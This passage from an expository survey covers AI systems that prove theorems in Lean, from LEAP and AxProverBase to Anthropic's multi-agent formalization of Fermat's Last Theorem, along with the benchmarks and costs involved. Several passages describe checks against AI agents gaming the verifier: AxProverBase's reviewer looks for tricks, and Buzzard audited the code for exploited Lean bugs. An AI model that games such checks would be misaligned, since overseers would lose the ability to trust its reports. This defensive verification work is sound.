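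A lemma can also be true but useless. Kung and colleagues removed LEAP's reviewer and tried problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition, which the full system had solved within two runs. Without the reviewer, LEAP failed eight times. In one case, it replaced a statement with its definition, then reversed the replacement and proposed the original statement as a new lemma. Lean accepted each step, so LEAP repeated the cycle until its budget ran out. This is only one problem, but it illustrates why a plan should be checked for usefulness as well as validity.

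### Results

LEAP solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, with at most two runs per problem. The median human score that year was 2 points out of 120. Gemini 3.1 Pro without LEAP solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. *Hilbert* (2025), an earlier system that also splits theorems recursively, solved four, and Aristotle solved nine.

A perfect score doesn't require splitting, since Numina-Lean-Agent, a more loosely organized coding agent, also solved all 12. So did MerLean-Prover and a system from the company Axiom. LEAP took 822 minutes in total, MerLean-Prover 789, and Axiom's system 2,682, but they ran on different models, so the times are weak evidence of which method is best.

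Twelve problems are also a small test. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai et al., 2026) used a similar method with an inexpensive open-weight model on the whole of PutnamBench. It solved 75.6% of the problems, and 88.8% when it could start from an informal proof on the harder ones. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved about 7% a year earlier.

Kung and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, Lean-IMO-Bench, with 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean experts wrote and checked the formal statements by hand. LEAP solved 42 problems (70%), and Aristotle, which has specialized proving components, solved 29 (48%). Kung and colleagues report that general-purpose models without LEAP solved under 10%, though in their detailed figures Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven problems (12%) with 128 attempts at each. A single attempt succeeded about 2% of the time.

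Further tests show where the improvement came from:

| Method, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 basic problems | 30 advanced problems |
|---|---|---|
| 128 separate whole proofs | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One proof with up to 20 revisions | 36.6% | – |
| Splitting, without sharing lemmas between branches | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Full LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Revising one proof using Lean's error messages worked better than writing 128 separate proofs. Splitting the theorem into lemmas brought the largest gain, but used much more computation than revising a single proof. Sharing lemmas, as the √2 sketch does with `even_of_sq`, raised the number of solved problems by three in the basic set and five in the advanced set. These gains are small, but they appear in both sets.

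Gemini seems to have had more trouble writing Lean than finding the mathematical idea. When Kung and colleagues gave it a correct informal proof of each problem, it still solved only 20.0% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones in 128 attempts.

LEAP was weak in geometry, where it solved two of 14 problems, and in advanced combinatorics, where it solved two of eight. It did better on a combinatorics research problem for which people supplied the informal argument. The problem, from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, is to divide the edges of a certain network into three closed paths that each visit every point once. LEAP turned about 20 pages on one part of the solution into more than 5,000 lines of Lean.

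### DreamProver: keeping lemmas for later

LEAP shares lemmas within one problem, while the system in *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps them for other problems. An earlier system, LEGO-Prover, also built a lemma library, but a later study found that it hardly ever reused the lemmas. Most lemmas are too specific to reuse. For example, a lemma about the numbers in one inequality is unlikely to help with another.

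DreamProver alternates between two stages. In the "wake" stage, it tries to prove a set of training theorems, splits the difficult ones into lemmas and collects them. In the "sleep" stage, it groups similar lemmas, and a language model proposes more general ones for each group. DreamProver keeps a proposed lemma only if it can prove it and the library contains nothing similar. When the library is full, it deletes the lemmas it has used least, so that the library stays below 100 lemmas and fits in the model's input. This avoids the premise selection problem, at least while the library covers only one area of mathematics.

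Zhang and colleagues built separate libraries for inequalities, number theory and combinatorics, each from 100 training problems, and tested them on new problems from the same area. With the same general-purpose model, DreamProver solved more problems than Hilbert in every area:

| Area | Hilbert | DreamProver |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 89 | 104 |
| Number theory | 16 | 37 |
| Combinatorics | 17 | 26 |

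It reused lemmas from its libraries in 71% of its successful proofs. The proofs were about half as long as Hilbert's, and the model wrote 48% less text to find them, not counting the work of building the libraries.

The quality of the library mattered more than its size. On the inequalities, DreamProver solved 55 problems without a library and 104 with one. When Zhang and colleagues built the library in a single pass instead of refining it repeatedly, DreamProver solved 76. When they also stopped grouping similar lemmas, the library became much larger, but DreamProver solved only 53 problems, slightly fewer than without a library.

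## AxProverBase: a general model with a compiler and library search

Systems such as LEAP and DreamProver have many parts, and each new system usually comes with a newer language model. When one beats its predecessors, it is hard to tell which part made the difference, or whether the newer model would have done as well alone. To separate these effects, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, started from a bare model and added one part at a time to build a simple agent called AxProverBase. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return.

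### The loop

AxProverBase receives a Lean file in which one theorem has no proof. It uses a general-purpose model, in most tests Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with no extra training in Lean. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model can send one batch of queries to LeanSearch, which searches Mathlib, and to an ordinary web search engine.
2. The model writes a proof. It may leave a `sorry` wherever it wants to see what remains to be proved.
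3. Lean compiles the file and returns any error messages. If there are no errors but the proof has gaps, the agent reports the open goal at each gap.
4. If the proof compiles with no gaps or new axioms, a second call to the language model checks that the theorem's statement is unchanged and looks for tricks that the automatic checks might miss.
5. After a failure, another call updates a short set of notes on what has gone wrong so far. The next round starts with these notes and the latest attempt.

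The loop stops when a proof passes every check or after a fixed number of rounds, which was 50 in the main tests.

Requena and colleagues print the full record of one algebra problem. It concerns a ring, a system with addition and multiplication in which ab need not equal ba. The task is to show that if ab = −ba, then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b². The proof is short on paper, because (a + b)² = a² + ab + ba + b² and the two middle terms cancel.

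The first attempt took the right approach but relied on `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities that assumes ab = ba. Lean reported that `ring` had made no progress and that a later step could not find ab + ba in the goal, because nothing had expanded the square. The notes recorded both problems and listed lemmas for expanding the square by hand, such as `sq` for x² = x · x and `add_mul` for multiplying out a bracket. The second attempt used these lemmas, and Lean accepted it.

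Library search did not help in the first round. The model searched for lemmas about expanding squares and got 12 results, several of them about power series. The final proof used none of the 12. The model could supply the lemmas it needed without search, but it used them only after an error message.

### What each part adds

Requena and colleagues ran their main comparison on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. Repeated refinement, the cycle of compiling, reading the errors and revising, brought the largest gain. Without it, 20 separate attempts per problem solved only about 5% of the problems.

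The arithmetic resembles that of splitting a theorem into lemmas. Take a proof with five parts, each of which the model gets right 25% of the time. In 20 separate attempts, the chance of getting all five right together at least once is about 2%. Now suppose that the error messages let the model keep the correct parts and rewrite only the faulty ones. The chance that all five are right after 20 rounds is

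```
(1 − 0.75^20)^5 ≈ 98%
```

The real gain is smaller because one error can hide another, a repair can break something that worked, and no repair will fix a proof whose plan is wrong.

Memory brought the second-largest gain. An agent that received only its latest attempt tended to repeat older mistakes. To address this, Requena and colleagues tried either supplying the last five attempts in full or letting the model keep notes. The notes worked better. With them, the agent proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower cost, and its results varied half as much between runs.

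The search tools helped least, but the test added Mathlib search and web search together, so it does not separate their effects. The test also added search last, so it does not show how much search would help a model without feedback or notes. Web search can also turn up published solutions to old Putnam problems. Requena and colleagues allow this because they consider writing Lean code that compiles to be the main bottleneck, but as a result their PutnamBench scores do not measure how well the agent finds proofs unaided.

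They also recorded the first error in every failed attempt. The full system had 53% fewer errors from nonexistent names and 26% fewer syntax errors than the version with feedback alone. The number of attempts that failed because goals remained open hardly changed. These failures are more useful because Lean has processed the rest of the proof and can report exactly what is missing.

Lemma selection works differently in AxProverBase than in a hammer. A hammer selects its lemmas before proof search begins, and the call usually fails if an essential one is missing. AxProverBase's model can cite a lemma from memory, describe the lemma it needs in a search query, or learn from an error message that it has the name wrong. LeanSearch compares texts as vectors, much as Magnushammer and LeanHammer do, but the model writes the query and can ignore the results, so a bad search may waste only one round.

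This probably explains why adding search made little difference. Choosing lemmas is still not easy, though. Before Requena and colleagues added the search tools, the model's largest sources of error were misidentifying and misusing Mathlib lemmas and tactics. Search can supply the right name, but the model still has to apply the lemma correctly.

### The choice of model

Requena and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. On their own, the models each solved about 5% of the problems in 20 attempts. Inside AxProverBase, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models.

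Much of the gap came from import errors rather than mathematical ones. A Lean file begins with imports, lines that load parts of a library. The Gemini models often named files from older versions of Mathlib or files that had never existed, although the prompt specified which version to use. Each bad import wasted a round. Bad imports were the first error in 56% of Flash's failed attempts and 33% of Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models.

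Such rankings change quickly. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro (the model LEAP used) and Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall on samples from miniF2F and a second benchmark.

Raising Opus's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer improved its results as much as doubling the number of rounds did, and cost much less. Sonnet gained almost nothing from the same increase.

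### Scores and costs

The final version used Opus 4.5 with the higher limit. Requena and colleagues compared it with published results on PutnamBench and on two sets of more advanced problems, FATE in algebra and LeanCat in category theory:

| Benchmark | AxProverBase | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Seed-Prover 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 54.7% | 7.1% | 87.9% |
| FATE-M (easiest) | 98.0% | 62.7% | – |
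| FATE-H | 66.0% | 3.0% | 80.0% |
| FATE-X (hardest) | 24.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| LeanCat | 59.0% | 9.0% | – |

AxProverBase had one run of up to 50 rounds per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was trained specially in Lean but gets no compiler feedback, had between 32 and 1,024 attempts. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 also has special training, uses feedback and search, and splits problems into lemmas. It could use up to ten days of processor time on a problem.

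LeanCat gives the clearest comparison because it includes a result for Opus 4.5 without the agent. The model alone solved 12% of the problems in four attempts, while AxProverBase solved 59%, so most of AxProverBase's score comes from the loop around the model.

AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem, including failures. Hilbert, which splits theorems recursively, scored about the same on PutnamBench but used roughly 100 times as many tokens. The two systems use different models, so splitting may not account for the whole difference in tokens.

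A higher spending limit still leads to more proofs. Aleph Prover, a commercial system, solved 500 of PutnamBench's 672 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* gives an average cost of about $68 and an average of about 18 lemmas per solved problem. The company has not published a detailed account of how the system works.

### Numina-Lean-Agent's search tools

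AxProverBase allows one batch of searches per round, whereas *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the model call any tool at any time. The system is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with added tools for Lean. The model can look at the goal at any point in a proof, run short code snippets, or try several tactics at the same place and compare the results.

It has three ways to look for a lemma:

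- Local search covers the current project and Lean's standard library. It is useful for checking whether a definition or lemma exists before citing it.
- Loogle searches Mathlib but is strict about the format of a query. To find the lemma about primes and powers from the √2 proof, one could enter `Nat.Prime, _ ∣ _ ^ _`, which asks for statements that mention primes and contain something dividing a power.
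- LeanDex accepts ordinary language, such as "a prime that divides a power divides its base". A language model interprets the query and looks through several libraries, including Mathlib.

Two more tools help with planning. One has Gemini 3 Pro write an informal proof and then check it. If the check finds an error, Gemini revises the proof, for up to 20 rounds. The tool accepts a proof only if it passes three separate checks. The other lets Claude consult other models when it is stuck.

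With Opus 4.5, Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, starting from formal statements that the Seed-Prover team had written. Liu and colleagues turned off internet search and allowed about $50 for most problems, but $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, which took 34 hours.

The agent solved 11 problems with the informal prover and four without it. Kung and colleagues had found that a correct informal proof did not help Gemini when it had to write the whole Lean proof without feedback. The results may differ because a plan becomes useful once the model can correct its Lean code, but the two tests also used different models and problems.

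The last and hardest problem, A5, was about permutations, and the agent kept getting stuck on one lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that its input had grown too long for it to work effectively on a single goal. They gave the lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context and a hint from GPT-5.2, and this worked. The agent was loosely organized, but it still needed to split off a lemma for this problem.

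### lean-eval

With PutnamBench nearly solved, researchers need harder problems. lean-eval is a public benchmark of difficult theorems, and anyone can submit proofs. According to the introduction on Lean's website, its problems should need at most a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib and preferably have a published informal proof.

A competition problem usually has a short solution that depends on a clever idea and fairly elementary facts. In lean-eval, the idea has often already been published, and the difficulty is formalizing a long argument and any background theory that Mathlib lacks. One problem is the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025. It states that a set in space that contains a unit line segment in every direction has dimension 3. The formal statement fits on one line once the definitions are in place, but the proof is a long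 research paper. Other problems require definitions as well as proofs. In one, the solver must construct the Jacobian of a curve, a standard object in algebraic geometry, and prove that it has the required properties.

A proof counts only if it passes comparator, a Lean tool that confirms that the theorem is the one in the reference file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. According to the instructions on Lean's package index, both Lean's own checker and nanoda, an independent implementation of the kernel, must accept the proof. Proofs earn no marks for readable or reusable code.

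In May 2026, the best system had solved 27 of the 55 problems then in lean-eval, according to Logical Intelligence. The benchmark has since grown. On the current leaderboard on Lean's website, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover is first with 264 solved problems, submitted between 29 August and 15 October 2026. A team called Humanfia is second with 262.

Humanfia's notes on its proofs describe a much larger system than AxProverBase. Its software repeatedly splits a theorem into smaller statements, which many agents prove in parallel. The proof of John Pardon's 2013 theorem about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces filled 5,271 Lean files. Models wrote all of it, but people built the software, prepared the starting material and chose which existing libraries the agents could use. For the Kakeya conjecture, the starting material included the relevant papers, a few Lean lemmas and notes on the route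 to follow.

The leaderboard is therefore good evidence of which theorems these teams can formalize, but weak evidence of which model or method is best, because teams can spend different amounts and prepare different material. Entry names can also be misleading. Humanfia's entry is still labeled "GPT 5.6 sol", although it used newer models for its hardest proofs.

### Renaming the natural numbers

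A theorem's proof may be in a model's training data. lean-eval does not prevent this, because its selection favors theorems with published proofs. New competition problems are a better test of reasoning. The 2025 Putnam took place in December, after the release of Opus 4.5, so the model could not have memorized the solutions. But a new problem may resemble an old one, and a familiar name such as `add_comm` can still help a model recall a proof from its training data.

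*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tests how much models depend on such names. Li took 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms, and replaced characters in the names of all definitions, operations, axioms and theorems with random ones. A fact such as a + b = b + a is still true and has the same proof, but nothing in the text identifies the operation as addition.

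Li used six levels of noise λ, from 0 to 1. The chance of replacing each character is

```
P = λ^2.5
```

At λ = 0.4, this changes about 10% of characters, so many names remain recognizable. At λ = 1, it changes every character. Li's program also inserts and deletes some characters at random.

The prompt contained the renamed definitions, all earlier theorems and the permitted tactics. It excluded Mathlib and powerful tactics such as `simp`, so a model had to rely on the facts in the prompt. Five models each attempted every theorem five times at each level, for 2,040 attempts per model, without feedback from Lean.

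Li then tested whether accuracy differed between noise levels. Each p-value in the table is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if renaming had no effect. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Model | p-value for accuracy | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | No |
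| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | No |

Renaming significantly reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li classes as general models. The accuracy of the other three, which Li classes as reasoning models, did not change significantly. All five took significantly longer to answer. Li concludes that the general models rely partly on familiar names, while the reasoning models can work from the logical structure alone.

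The second conclusion is less secure than the first. With only five runs per level, the test could miss a modest drop, and GPT-5's result is close to the threshold. The longer response times may reflect harder reasoning, but random names also take more tokens to read and write.

Renaming also leaves the structure of arithmetic intact, so a model could in principle recognize it. Li found no case in which a model explicitly did so, but suggests that entirely new systems of axioms would be a stricter test. Li also suggests letting models see Lean's error messages, as AxProverBase does.

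All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so Li's results give little evidence of how much the 2026 models behind the top lean-eval entries depend on familiar names.

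## Fermat's Last Theorem: 29,511 theorems in eleven days

The hardest problems in lean-eval require formalizing a long published proof. People used to do this by hand, and formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture took Hales and his colleagues about 20 work-years. Between September 2025 and March 2026, AI took over most of this work.

Hales begins his account of the change with the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. The company Math Inc. used an AI system to formalize it in September 2025, but people had to guide the system whenever it got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban, who had worked on HOL(y)Hammer, reported the autoformalization (formalization by AI) of large parts of a standard topology textbook. The formalization took two weeks and ran to 130,000 lines.

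In March, Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the densest packing of equal spheres in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing one for 8 dimensions. Ju and colleagues point out that, for 8 dimensions, its system started from a human-prepared blueprint, an informal plan of the proof divided into linked definitions and lemmas. For 24 dimensions, the system worked from the original paper. It wrote about 500,000 lines, later pruned to 200,000.

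Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger target, and the only one of Wiedijk's 100 theorems that still had no complete formal proof. Anthropic's models finished one on 17 August 2026, after an 11-day run.

### The statement and the proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) examines the Lean version, which takes natural numbers a, b, c and n, assumes that n is at least 3 and that a, b and c are greater than 0, and concludes that `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`.

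The statement uses only natural numbers, addition, powers and order, so a reader can check it without knowing the theory behind the proof.

The models did not look for a new proof. They followed a 1995 account by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor of the argument that Andrew Wiles had completed with Taylor's help. In outline:

1. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to prove the theorem for 4 and for each odd prime p.
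2. A solution of aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ would give an unusual elliptic curve, the Frey curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
3. The points of an elliptic curve can be added together. Barry Mazur's work implies that the points of the Frey curve that give zero when multiplied by p form an "irreducible" system, which means roughly that it has no smaller self-contained part.
4. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular. Its numbers of points modulo different primes match the coefficients of a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
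5. By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, there would then also be a modular form of a very simple type, called weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so the solution cannot exist either.

The fourth step, the longest, starts from a theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell about the prime 3. For curves where 3 does not work, it switches to the prime 5. It then "lifts" modularity from this limited information to the whole curve.

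The version of the argument that the models proved works only for primes from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes are all regular, and an earlier Lean project, flt-regular, had already proved the theorem for regular primes, as Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led a human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024.

### Why the first attempts failed

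Several earlier attempts with Claude had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, adds that the agents duplicated work. These attempts still contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate.

The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, had built with colleagues at Columbia. Its basic unit is a "card", which holds one theorem statement and a description of it in ordinary language. The proof goes in a separate file. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe the format, and the first lemma from the √2 sketch can illustrate it. The statement file would contain

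```
theorem even_of_sq (a b : ℕ) (h : 2*a^2 = b^2) : 2 ∣ b := by
  sorry
```

and the proof file would contain

```
theorem solution (a b : ℕ) (h : 2*a^2 = b^2) : 2 ∣ b :=
  Nat.prime_two.dvd_of_dvd_pow (Dvd.intro _ h)
```

Prove2Me compiles the proof and checks that `solution` has exactly the same type as the statement. Another agent can import the statement file and use `even_of_sq` to prove that √2 is irrational before anyone has proved the lemma. The platform marks a theorem as proved once every statement that its proof imports has its own proof.

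In an ordinary Lean project, a change to one proof makes Lean recompile every file that depends on it. On Prove2Me, other files depend only on a theorem's statement, which nobody can edit once it is posted. An agent can therefore rewrite a proof without affecting anyone else's work.

The links between statements form a graph, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. A new agent, or one whose context had filled up, could read the state of the project from the graph. Agents can also search the descriptions on the platform, and its instructions are to look for an existing theorem before posting a new one. This search is a form of premise selection in which the library grows while the agents use it.

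How much Prove2Me contributed to the success is uncertain. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* says only the platform changed between failure and success, but Anthropic's account does not identify the model used in the failed attempts. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalized 151,000 lines from a textbook in 13 days, while another group's earlier textbook project used 30,000 agents for 130,000 lines. They point out that models also improved between the two projects, so their figures cannot separate the platform's effect from that of better models.

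### One statement from draft to proof

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning that let readers follow some individual statements. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in them.

One group of statements concerned points of order 19 on elliptic curves, meaning points that give zero when multiplied by 19 but not by any smaller positive integer. Mazur proved that an elliptic curve with rational coefficients has no such point with rational coordinates.

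The agents split this case into smaller statements. Two numbers, b and c, describe a curve with a point of order 19, and they have to satisfy a certain polynomial equation. One card stated that a given formula turns each such pair into a rational point on another curve:

```
y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15
```

A second card listed the only three rational points on this curve, (5, 9), (5, −10) and a point at infinity. This reduces an infinite search for b and c to a few cases.

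Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. At 3:13 on the second morning, a reviewing agent checked the formula's algebra and noted that its denominator must not be zero. It also checked the listed points. For (5, 9), for example, the left side is 81 + 9 = 90 and the right side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90. It relied on published results for the claim that there are no other points, and on a numerical check for one identity in the formula.

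Such a review is much weaker than a proof, but it only has to show that a statement is worth trying to prove. The platform marked the order-19 case as proved the same day.

### False lemmas

On Prove2Me, a false lemma blocks every proof that imports it. An agent can show that a lemma is false by proving its negation. In one of Chen and colleagues' own projects, an agent disproved a lemma this way, and the agent that had proposed the lemma posted a new version with the missing boundary condition.

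Reviews also missed errors. On the last morning of the Fermat run, a reviewing agent reported that a lemma it had approved was false. Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. No one had yet started writing a proof that used the lemma.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had assumed that two maps must be the same if they give the same result after multiplication by a number r. This assumption can fail. For example, 30° and 210° are different directions, but doubling them gives 60° and 420°, which are the same direction.

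The assumption is correct for maps that respect addition on the curves, but the lemma also allowed maps that do not, such as a shift by a fixed point. If r times that point is zero, the shift disappears after multiplication by r. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

The agents could repair false statements quickly. At 10:10 a.m. on the ninth day, an agent discovered that a statement was false as written, and by 12:54 p.m. the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it. Anthropic reports that reviews caught several false statements early, but does not give a total or say how many they missed.

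### The run in figures

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Theorems in the final proof | 29,511 |
| Theorems proved during the run | about 30,300 |
| Supporting lemmas inside the proof files | about 533,000 |
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million |
| Lines without generated boilerplate | about 10.5 million |
| Output tokens | about six billion |

Dozens of agents worked in parallel, using a general-purpose research model that Anthropic had not released and describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They proved nearly two theorems a minute on average, and the average theorem took about 440 lines, 18 supporting lemmas and 200,000 tokens. The number of theorems depends on how finely the agents divided the argument, and most are intermediate steps that no textbook would list separately.

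The agents' time estimates were often far too long. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, one agent finished a step estimated at "weeks" in two hours and 16 minutes. It explained that a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained most of the difficult part.

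Ribet's theorem and the lifting step stayed open until 10 p.m. on 17 August, when an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds, the platform marked both results and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

Anthropic has not published the cost. The Next Web multiplied the six billion tokens by Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million and got $300,000. This estimate is rough. It leaves out input tokens and the failed attempts, but Anthropic's own costs per token are presumably below its prices. Smaller projects cost much less. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days.

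### What people supplied

People wrote one line of Lean for the run, the statement of the theorem, and no other mathematics. They occasionally offered encouragement or set priorities. Anthropic quotes two of Peng's messages, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

The agents also built on a great deal of earlier human work. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had set out the argument, and the research papers behind it supplied further details. Mathlib provided the basic mathematics. The agents followed the blueprint from Buzzard's project for the opening reduction to the Frey curve. They also adapted 106 files from that project and from flt-regular. These files make up less than 0.2% of the finished proof's files, but they include part of the machinery for the lifting step.

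People had also built Prove2Me and the harness, and had decided to change the method after the first attempts failed. The 11 days do not include any of this preparation.

The intermediate statements received less human attention than Prove2Me normally requires. On the platform's public projects, a person has to confirm the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the main lemmas before agents start work. In the Fermat run, Claude agents wrote and reviewed the intermediate statements themselves. This was acceptable for proving the theorem because the theorem's statement uses none of the definitions the agents introduced.

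### Rechecking the proof

When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one of the agents warned the team against announcing that they had formalized it. Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes that the statements it imports are true. If the proof of lemma A imported lemma B and the proof of B imported A, each file would compile, but neither lemma would be proved. So someone had to check that the imports formed no such circles and that every chain of them ended in a complete proof.

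The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, outside the platform. A day later they built everything as a single Lean project. This build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one the agents proved.

Two outside tools then checked the released files. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. The independent checker nanoda also accepted every declaration. The team had modified nanoda slightly for speed but not changed its rules for accepting proofs.

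Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself. According to The Next Web, he also looked for signs that the agents had exploited a bug in Lean. He had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then read the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a convenience tactic. He concluded that such an exploit was extremely unlikely, especially since the code visibly develops the mathematics that the proof needs.

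Together, these checks are very strong evidence for the final theorem, but much weaker evidence that the intermediate results match the famous theorems they are named after.

### Restricted theorems

The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases that the argument needed. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite these results as formalizations of the general theorems. The lemma `even_of_sq` is similarly restricted. It is enough for √2, but a version for every prime would be more useful in a library.

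Some definitions are also narrower or different. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve by several equivalent geometric conditions, such as the existence of a certain kind of map onto the curve. The Lean definition requires only that the coefficients of a modular form match the curve's point counts at suitable primes. Deriving the geometric conditions from this requires a further theorem, which Asher did not find in the code. Another definition, for the modular forms in Ribet's step, applies only to Frey curves.

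Asher had one AI agent compare selected results with the papers and a second agent check its report. The comparison found no mathematical error in the papers or the Lean code. However, a number theorist who wanted to use one of these results for a different problem would often have to prove a more general version first.

### The quality of the code

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the code. Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and that about a fifth of the lines in those files are exact copies. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

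This duplication happened even though Prove2Me was designed to encourage reuse. Its search covers the cards, but most of the 533,000 supporting lemmas were inside individual proofs. An agent that needed a small fact could easily prove it again without knowing that hundreds of other files already contained it. The duplication does not affect correctness, but it makes line counts a poor measure of how much mathematics the project contains.

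The division into cards also gives the project an unusual file structure. Ullrich (2026), who created Lean 4 with de Moura, counted 60,475 files, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines, against Mathlib's 186, but over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines.

The code is hard to read as well. The agents' notes mixed mathematics with project management, and the team removed them before publication. Many lemmas have machine-generated names. According to the README, the code is not meant for Mathlib in its present form.

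It is also hard to maintain. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed (26%), and 5,672 of them (19% of the total) needed individual repairs. The code already included generated preambles, 31% of its bytes, that turn off some of Lean's automatic features to reduce the effect of library changes on the proofs.

A full build takes five hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard estimates that this is nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib takes. Lean normally limits how much computation a proof can use, but about 11,700 files change that limit, some raising it to up to 2,000 times the default and others removing it.

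### Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard thinks the formalization adds essentially nothing to mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, and he writes in Xena that most number theorists were 100% sure. As far as he can tell, the Lean proof follows the early literature faithfully and contains no new ideas.

He is much more impressed by what it shows about autoformalization. If AI can formalize thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days, he expects that it will soon be able to formalize new research as it appears. This would make refereeing easier and reveal where published papers rely on results "known to the experts" but which nobody has written down. He is particularly interested in the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory whose literature he does not entirely trust.

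In a statement for Anthropic, Buzzard also called the output of autoformalization "robust enough to be built upon". The run supports this in one sense, since the agents built thousands of theorems on earlier ones they had written. Other people would find it harder to build on the published code, because of its restricted theorems and the repairs it needs after each Lean upgrade.

The result has not ended Buzzard's own project, which has a five-year grant of £1 million. He had promised only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, which is less than Anthropic delivered. But he is following a more modern proof, and he has also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create an interactive document for exploring the argument. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

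## Proofs about programs: 123 open-source libraries

The statement of a theorem about a program takes longer to read than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it has to describe the program, the machine that runs it and what the program should do.

### A model, a specification and an invariant

A correctness proof starts from a model, which is a mathematical description of what the program does when it runs, and a specification, which states what it should do. The proof shows that every run the model allows meets the specification. Take this short function:

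```
square(n):
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        s = s + 2*i + 1
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

The function `square(n)` computes n² by adding odd numbers. For n = 4, it adds 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 and returns 16. In a simple model, the variables s and i are natural numbers and the lines run in order. The specification is that `square(n)` returns n² for every natural number n.

A test can confirm this for n = 4 or n = 1,000, but not for every n. A proof can't go through the loop pass by pass either, because the number of passes depends on n. It uses an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop:

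```
s = i²  and  i ≤ n
```

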